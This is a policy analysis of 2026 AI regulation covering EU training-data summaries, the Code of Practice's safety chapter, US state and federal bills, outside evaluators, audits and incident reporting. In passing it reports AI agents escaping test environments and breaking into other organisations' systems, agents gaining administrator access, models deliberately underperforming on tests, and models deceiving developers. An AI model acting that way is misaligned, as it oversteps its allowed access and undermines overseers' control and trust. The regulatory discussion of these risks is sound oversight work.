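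By August many of the large companies had published a summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which edition they used, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not know which ones to block. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, also had great difficulty finding the summaries.

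In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Small or public projects such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France got the best grades. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

These grades don't show whether a developer broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional answers as if compulsory, and outsiders can't compare a summary with the actual training data. The scoring also drops questions that don't apply, so Bria AI, which trained its image model only on licensed works, scored well with little to disclose. But the missing domain names are an omission under any scoring method, since the template explicitly asks for them.

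### The Commission's requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the European Commission had used them to ask more than 30 companies to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules. She said it had written to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright.

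Separately, some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions about how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name any of the companies, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

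According to Virkkunen, the copyright requests targeted companies that had failed to provide information, rather than those that had provided vague information. A company that had answered informal questions and published a thin summary might not have received one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated nine days after the requests went out, still left out the domain names. The AI Office has yet to show whether it will reject a summary that has an entry in every field but lacks the requested information.

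### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems and services offered to Californians, including those released since 2022, and has no compute or revenue threshold. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning. A small company that fine-tunes a chatbot may have to publish a training data summary in California even if it is well below the EU's one-third test.

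Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets before each new release or substantial modification. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether the developer bought or licensed any. Unlike the EU's template, the law directly requires developers to say whether the data includes personal information or works protected by copyright. But it provides no standard form and doesn't require a list of domains. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law also doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

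*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that such disclosures are too vague to help creators. Almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so an illustrator who reads "yes" learns nothing about her own drawings. If American courts decide that training is fair use, even precise information would not protect her. Information is more useful in Europe, where a rights holder can use it to check whether a developer respected an opt-out.

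xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. A federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026, and the court had not published a decision ten days later.

### Objections from rights holders and developers

Rights holders complain that the European summaries are too coarse. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, and of works used later to generate answers. The summaries also give the amount of data in very broad ranges. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, found that GPT-5.5 falls in the same range as an open model with three billion parameters.

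The European Commission replies that the Act requires only a summary, which its preamble describes as comprehensive but not "technically detailed". That is a fair reading of the Act, but the Commission's answer relies on a domain list that the largest companies don't publish and on enquiries they may ignore. An itemised list could run to billions of entries, many with no identifiable owner. Requiring providers to tell a rights holder whether they used a particular domain would meet much of the need at far lower cost. The Commission has promised to explore other ways for rights holders to get information.

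Developers object that training data is a trade secret. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called it one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The Commission answers that the template already protects the most valuable information, such as the exact mix of sources and how developers select and filter data. A list of domains would tell competitors something, but probably not much, since they crawl the same web. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued in *EU Training Data Transparency* for listing the largest domains and noted that Google DeepMind had once published a top 20.

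*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) responds to the objection about cost by arguing that small research teams have produced good summaries, so wealthy companies can too. The comparison is not exact, because these teams often use simpler, mostly public data. But a company that crawls the web can compile a domain list from its own records. Fear of lawsuits seems a more likely reason than cost for omitting the list. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

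## Duties to assess and reduce severe risks

A provider could document its model, respect copyright and publish a full training summary, and still release something dangerous. For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* therefore adds duties that concern safety itself. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave (paragraph 1(a));
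- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level (1(b));
- track and report serious incidents (1(c));
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity (1(d)).

The article does not define how much risk is too much or mention safety frameworks. Further detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts spent nine months drafting.

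### The Code's legal status

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. None exists yet for these duties. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption, although the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow it.

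Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories.

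A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission, it must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a standard of comparison even for Meta, which refused to sign. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the text at least every two years.

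The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They have urged the Commission to reserve the upper tier for the most advanced models.

### One model, from framework to report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes a process that a developer must complete before releasing a model and repeat when the risks change. Some parts of the process are fixed, and the developer decides the rest.

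| Step | Article 55 | What the chapter fixes | What the developer judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a safety framework | 1(b) | Topics, deadlines, a full copy for the AI Office | The policies in it |
| Identify risks | 1(b) | Four risks that every developer assesses | Which other risks are systemic; the scenarios |
| Test the model | 1(a) | State-of-the-art methods, a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, and usually outside evaluators | Which tests to run |
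| Estimate the risk | 1(b) | An estimate of probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Compare it with risk tiers | 1(b) | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
| Mitigate | 1(b), 1(d) | Safeguards that withstand attack | Which safeguards |
| Decide | 1(b) | No release while the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
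| Send a model report | 1(a), 1(b), 1(d) | Contents and deadline | The argument for release |

Suppose the Californian developer behind the hiring tool signs the Code and trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model turns out to give partial help with a biological weapon.

The developer must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out when the developer will run quick tests during training, the risk tiers, the safeguards planned for each tier and who is responsible. The developer must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the developer reviews the framework at least once a year, including any failures to follow it, and logs each change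 with the reasons.

Next, it identifies the risks. Every developer has to assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must consider biological weapons even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. It must also consider other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, but it decides which of them are systemic. For each risk it writes scenarios. In one, a biology graduate with a modest laboratory uses the model for several months to plan experiments and work out why they failed. The chapter doesn't specify how many scenarios the developer needs or how detailed they should be.

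The tests must get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. The testers therefore need suitable tools and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests.

It suggests, but does not require, an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The developer recruits 40 biology graduates and gives them a harmless planning exercise that resembles part of the scenario. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, against five of the 20 without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise about a third of the time even if the model gave no help. The chapter mentions large enough samples as one sign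 of a sound test but sets no minimum, and a bigger study would take longer. Developers may not run an uplift study at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded comparison of nine companies, found no uplift trials on the flagship models it examined.

The developer must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It may use words, such as "unlikely" and "very high impact", instead of numbers.

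For the four compulsory risks, the developer must set tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Suppose the next biological tier begins at an uplift of 25 points. The model's measured uplift is 20 points, but the developer must also allow a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements. With a margin of 10 points, the developer treats any uplift of 15 or more as reaching the tier, so the model needs stronger safeguards, whereas a margin of 3 points would put the cutoff at 22 and the model would not need them. If the tier began at 40 points, the model would fall below the cutoff with either margin. The chapter requires the developer to justify the tiers and margins but does not specify numbers for them.

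If the developer chooses the larger margin, it could remove hazardous papers from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit some functions to vetted laboratories. It must check that these safeguards survive attempts to trick or retrain the model. Filters and refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, so the same test result could be acceptable for a model that stays on the developer's computers but not for one that anyone can download.

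With the safeguards in place, the developer assesses the risks again. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds them acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until further safeguards have made the risks acceptable. The developer makes this decision without needing the AI Office's approval.

The developer must give the AI Office a model report by the day of release. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describes the known limits of its safeguards and its plans for the next six months. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer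 generally has to update the report every six months while the model is among its most capable. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office can therefore question the 25-point tier or the 40-person study, but customers may already be using the model by the time it does.

### Protecting the weights

Most of these safeguards also fail if somebody steals the weights. Article 55 requires only an "adequate" level of protection. The chapter is more specific, and describes the attackers that every developer must plan for. Besides insiders, they include outside groups, other than states, with these resources:

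- the skills of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- several months and up to €1 million for the operation;
- substantial existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company.

The developer must keep a register of every device and location that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and limit who can access them. It must also check the backgrounds of staff with access and have its defences tested regularly. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

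The chapter counts the model itself as a possible insider, so the developer must also isolate it in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

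A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million trying to steal a leading model. The developer must also consider "other expected threat actors", and a frontier company would struggle to argue that no government is interested in its weights. But the chapter sets no specific level of protection against states.

The security measures do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and they end once the developer publishes the weights. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little in either case. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will become exempt.

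### Framework duties in California and New York

A law can require a developer to have a safety plan, to follow it, or to reach a level of safety that the law itself sets. California's SB 53 imposes the first two requirements on large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also cover how developers protect their models against theft.

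According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but a company has to follow the framework it writes. The company may change its framework if it publishes the new version. JD Supra's *California SB 53* adds that it may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*, called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

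New York's RAISE Act has the same core requirements. CSIS found that both laws, like the Code, require developers to adopt a framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. Neither law requires an outside evaluator or covers large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. More demanding American proposals have failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes this requirement.

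In the example, the developer would have to publish how it assesses help with biological weapons, and then follow what it published. It could set its tier at 40 points, or write only that it will consider further safeguards where appropriate. California could penalise it for breaking or misrepresenting its framework, but would have little basis for penalising it for having a weak one.

The EU requires more. The developer's framework must cover certain topics and be state of the art, and the developer may not proceed while risks are unacceptable. The developer defines "acceptable", so the EU doesn't set a level of safety either, but it adds a regulator that receives the developer's reasons and can dispute them.

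If a company's main duty is to follow its own plan, a vague plan is safer for the company. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model, against risks such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

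OpenAI acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous and that it had only approximate tests for such autonomy. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said he did not find the wording ambiguous. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation, Nolan reports. Whoever was right, OpenAI faced the accusation only because it had promised something fairly specific. A company that had promised no safeguards at that risk level could not have been accused of failing to provide them.

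### How published frameworks score

Two groups have graded the published frameworks in detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest standard), and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher proposed each score and two others reviewed it.

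The median score among the twelve companies was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute had a panel of seven experts give letter grades in the areas they knew, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and then averaged the grades. The table shows its grades for safety frameworks beside the earlier percentage scores.

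| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Score, 2025 | Grade, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | No | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Alibaba | No | No published framework | D- |
| Z.ai | No | No published framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No published framework | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No published framework | F |

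Signing is a poor indicator of the quality of a developer's framework. Meta refused to sign but did better in both assessments than xAI, which signed. Mistral also signed but had published no framework.

The panel mainly complained that companies' commitments had become weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers also found few numerical thresholds and noted that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group.

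Neither assessment measures compliance with the law. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code but do not follow it, and the Future of Life Institute gave its panel the Code and the state laws only as background. A company can also give the AI Office a fuller framework than it publishes. Anthropic has a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues did not grade because they found the company's main policy more comprehensive. They graded the May 2025 version of that policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

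The two sets of results are not independent either, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The percentages are low partly because the companies are compared with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful benchmark may be the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, which is 54 percent, three times the median.

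An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compared companies' practices with the Code and judged that they fell short of it. The failings it listed included weak independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds. The Code requires measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, so a company whose full framework has none would be in breach. Outsiders cannot check this because only the AI Office sees the full frameworks and model reports.

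Developers may also fail to follow a good framework. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, concluded that implementation "can be mixed". Stelling and colleagues point out, for example, that xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

### Whether developers should set their own limits

Critics object that all these laws let the regulated companies choose their own limits. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. Competition makes this worse, because if each company may relax its safeguards when a rival has done so, standards can fall everywhere without any company breaking its own framework. The Code has no exception for rivals' conduct, so a signatory that relaxed its safeguards for this reason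 would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The usual reply is that regulators have no agreed measure to impose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI model evaluator METR, found substantial differences between companies' policies. Nvidia and Cohere, for example, emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic ones. The frameworks' scores also support this view. Even a combination of the best practices from all twelve would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk.

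Aviation regulators could learn from accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and nobody wants to wait for one. A legislature that set a legal threshold of 25 points of uplift would be guessing at the right number, and developers could design their studies to produce results just below it.

This reply is convincing about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, but much weaker as a defence of the companies' other discretion. In governance, a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 percent, but the median company scores 20 percent. Appointing a senior risk officer or commissioning an internal audit requires no new science, and other industries have done both for decades. The Code already describes such arrangements in some detail, while SB 53 leaves them to the company.

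The rules on theft also show that a regulator can set a standard without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. An attack by ten professionals with €1 million is a somewhat arbitrary benchmark, but a security team can test its defences against it.

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI itself urged California to adopt more specific duties, requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and quotes the head of an AI control company, who warned that the cost of such duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That risk is a reason to limit them to the largest developers, as SB 53 already does.

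Writing a framework that follows the Code is also feasible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a fictional developer that any company may copy. It is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

The next review of the Code, due by July 2027, could narrow developers' discretion without fixing an acceptable level of risk. It could require all signatories to run the same uplift study, with a minimum number of participants, and to state their tiers on the same scale. If one developer then set its biological tier at 15 points and another at 40, the AI Office could ask the second to explain the difference.

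## Outside evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protection

Most of what a regulator learns about a model comes from the company that built it. In the biological weapon example, the developer both runs the study and writes the report. If the developer makes a mistake or leaves something out, the AI Office may have no way to tell. Outside evaluators and employees can provide information missing from the developer's account, and incident reporting rules require the developer to disclose when something has gone wrong.

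### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Under the European Commission's safety chapter, both independent evaluators and the developer's own staff must normally test a model. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer, and they need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. It may not store or analyse their questions or the model's answers without permission, because it could then learn what is on the test.

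A developer can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, though a new frontier model will rarely qualify. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk.

The other exception applies when the developer can't find anyone qualified. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the example, the model didn't need the stronger biological safeguards with a safety margin of 3 points. If the developer widened the margin to 6 points because there was no outside test, the cutoff would drop from 22 to 19 and the model, with an uplift of 20, would need them. But the developer chooses the margin,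 so it decides how far the exception lowers the cutoff.

The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the model report, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. This exception is a weak point because a developer could write a strict agreement before testing starts. But the developer would still have to send the AI Office all the relevant test results and explain how the evaluators' views affected its decision.

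The chapter gives outsiders stronger rights after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. They also normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days (about six weeks). Customers will be using the model during that time, but the limit prevents developers from suppressing a researcher's discovery of a serious flaw indefinitely.

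### Audits of the company

Testing a model does not show whether its developer keeps its promises. Outside biologists could confirm the 20-point uplift without learning that the company had ignored its own safety margin. American proposals therefore concentrate on auditing developers.

| Scheme | Who must hire an outsider | What the outsider judges | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | What the model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Before release, and again when the risks change |
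| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Large frontier developers | Whether the developer complies and whether it reduces risks adequately | Every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: audit | Large frontier developers | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: verification | Very large frontier developers | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
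| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's internal controls work | No date for a report |

Neither federal proposal is law. Both would create "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the government licenses to examine developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would also let the government order an extra audit after an incident or a major change to a model. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 but has no licensing system for the auditors.

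The July bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, separates two jobs that the June draft had combined. An ordinary auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Such an audit would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's framework, but it would not help when a framework promises very little.

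The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Unlike the state laws, the bill sets a standard for this. A very large developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent expects a loss of $10 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who puts it at 5 percent expects a loss of $50 billion and rejects them. Nobody can currently measure that probability well enough to say which verifier is right.

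The verifier's incentives are better designed. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. It must also describe any limits on what it could see. If a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the verifier loses its licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That should discourage leniency, although it may encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

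### The White House deadline

The only American scheme with a deadline this year is a voluntary two-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's term. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

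The dates came later, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House published them on 3 December on its Rapid Response 47 account on X, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

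The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. A good auditor could use that month to argue for better standards, but each company writes its own standards. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord requires. In October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. The company's criteria for evaluators include expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and independence, which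 rules out holding equity in Anthropic.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and reviewed the section of the company's August risk report on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could hardly have reached that conclusion, because METR had also seen a private version and much other unpublished data.

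The arrangement limited what METR could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

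Those rights matter because without them, readers could not tell a weak argument from one whose evidence had been removed. But readers still have to take METR's word for much of the evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the full text could ask another expert to check METR's interpretation. Anthropic's arrangement does not guarantee a second check. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

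OpenAI has four outside assessors. Together they are less likely than a single assessor to overlook a problem, but if each has only a narrow task, they may all know the company less well than an employee would.

### Private verifiers or government testers

In most of these schemes, the company under examination pays the evaluators. The July bill forbids payment by result, but it does not stop a developer from choosing a different auditor the next year. An auditor with one or two very large clients will know that an unfavorable report could lose it one of them. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they can spread the risk over hundreds of clients, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

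Commercial ties between evaluators and developers can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help large companies adopt its models. Accenture is too big to depend on this business, but it profits when customers trust Claude. A rule against holding shares would not cover that interest.

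Government testers do not depend on developers for business. They can also use classified information, such as how weapons programmes have failed, and a government can combine what it learns from several companies. But they depend on politicians, and an administration that wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome bad news about them. The American task force reports to a president who thinks companies should police themselves. Government findings are also no more certain to be published. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of its own agents' misbehaviour, but another government could classify such a finding, and its testers would have no contractual right to object.

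Regulators and private evaluators are both short of experts. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit more like the British institute, with active headhunting and unusually high pay. The July bill would not require verification until a year after the first licensed verifier has room for a client, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage of verifiers. The six companies in the White House accord must now all find auditors within the same few weeks.

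The stronger arrangement would combine private evaluators with government oversight. Private groups already have much of the talent, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold is evidence that at least one of them can be candid. But a regulator should assign the verifier or collect its fee from the developer, and should receive the unredacted report. The July bill would license verifiers and send their reports straight to the government, but developers would still choose and pay them. Some legislators would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies.

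### What counts as an incident

Evaluations are meant to find dangers before they cause harm, while incident reports are how the authorities learn of failures that have already happened. The laws differ considerably on which failures must be reported.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
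| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
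| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model's deception of its developer that clearly increases catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | The state office that oversees the Act |
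| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | As California, but theft of weights and loss of control count even without harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department; in urgent cases, law enforcement |

The June draft kept California's deadlines but, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, did not require actual harm. It also left out deception, which the July bill restored.

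Under the Code, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If the Californian developer discovers on 1 July that its model helped someone break into a hospital's network, it must tell the AI Office by 6 July what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how it is responding. If the problem continues, an update is due by 3 August and at least every four weeks after that. If the developer resolves the problem on 1 September, a final report with an analysis of the causes is due by 31 October. The developer must keep its records for at least five years, and reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

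However, the developer may never learn of the incident. If the Lyon firm's hiring tool discriminates because of a fault in the model, the evidence is in the scores the tool gave to applicants the developer has never heard of. Signatories must therefore follow press reports, police reports and incident databases, and tell downstream companies how to report problems. The developer of an open-weight model may have no other way to learn of incidents.

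The developer also decides whether an event is serious enough to report. A developer that fears bad publicity has a reason to call a serious incident a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Mascellino, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other people's systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. Nobody had asked the models to attack these targets.

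California's SB 53 was in force and covered both companies, but it probably did not require a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law might still apply if an agent misled its own developer to escape the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The developer would also have to conclude that the deception clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe, and would then have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

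New York's law would have shortened the deadline to 72 hours, but it had not taken effect. It also has the same gap as California's law, because neither counts an agent escaping and breaking into several companies as a loss of control unless somebody gets hurt.

The Code fits the incidents much better. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and a cyberattack by a model would very likely count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The companies would have had five days from learning of the model's role to notify the AI Office. Anthropic could have covered several similar cases in one report if it met the deadline for the first. This assumes that the AI Act applies to a model still in testing, which is disputed. The Commission has been making inquiries into the incidents.

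If the FRONTIER Act had been law, both companies would probably have had to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that they had lost control of a model. The July text doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it lost control of a test environment and regained it within hours. That argument would be weak after an agent had entered a third party's computers, but a company with three days to decide might still try it.

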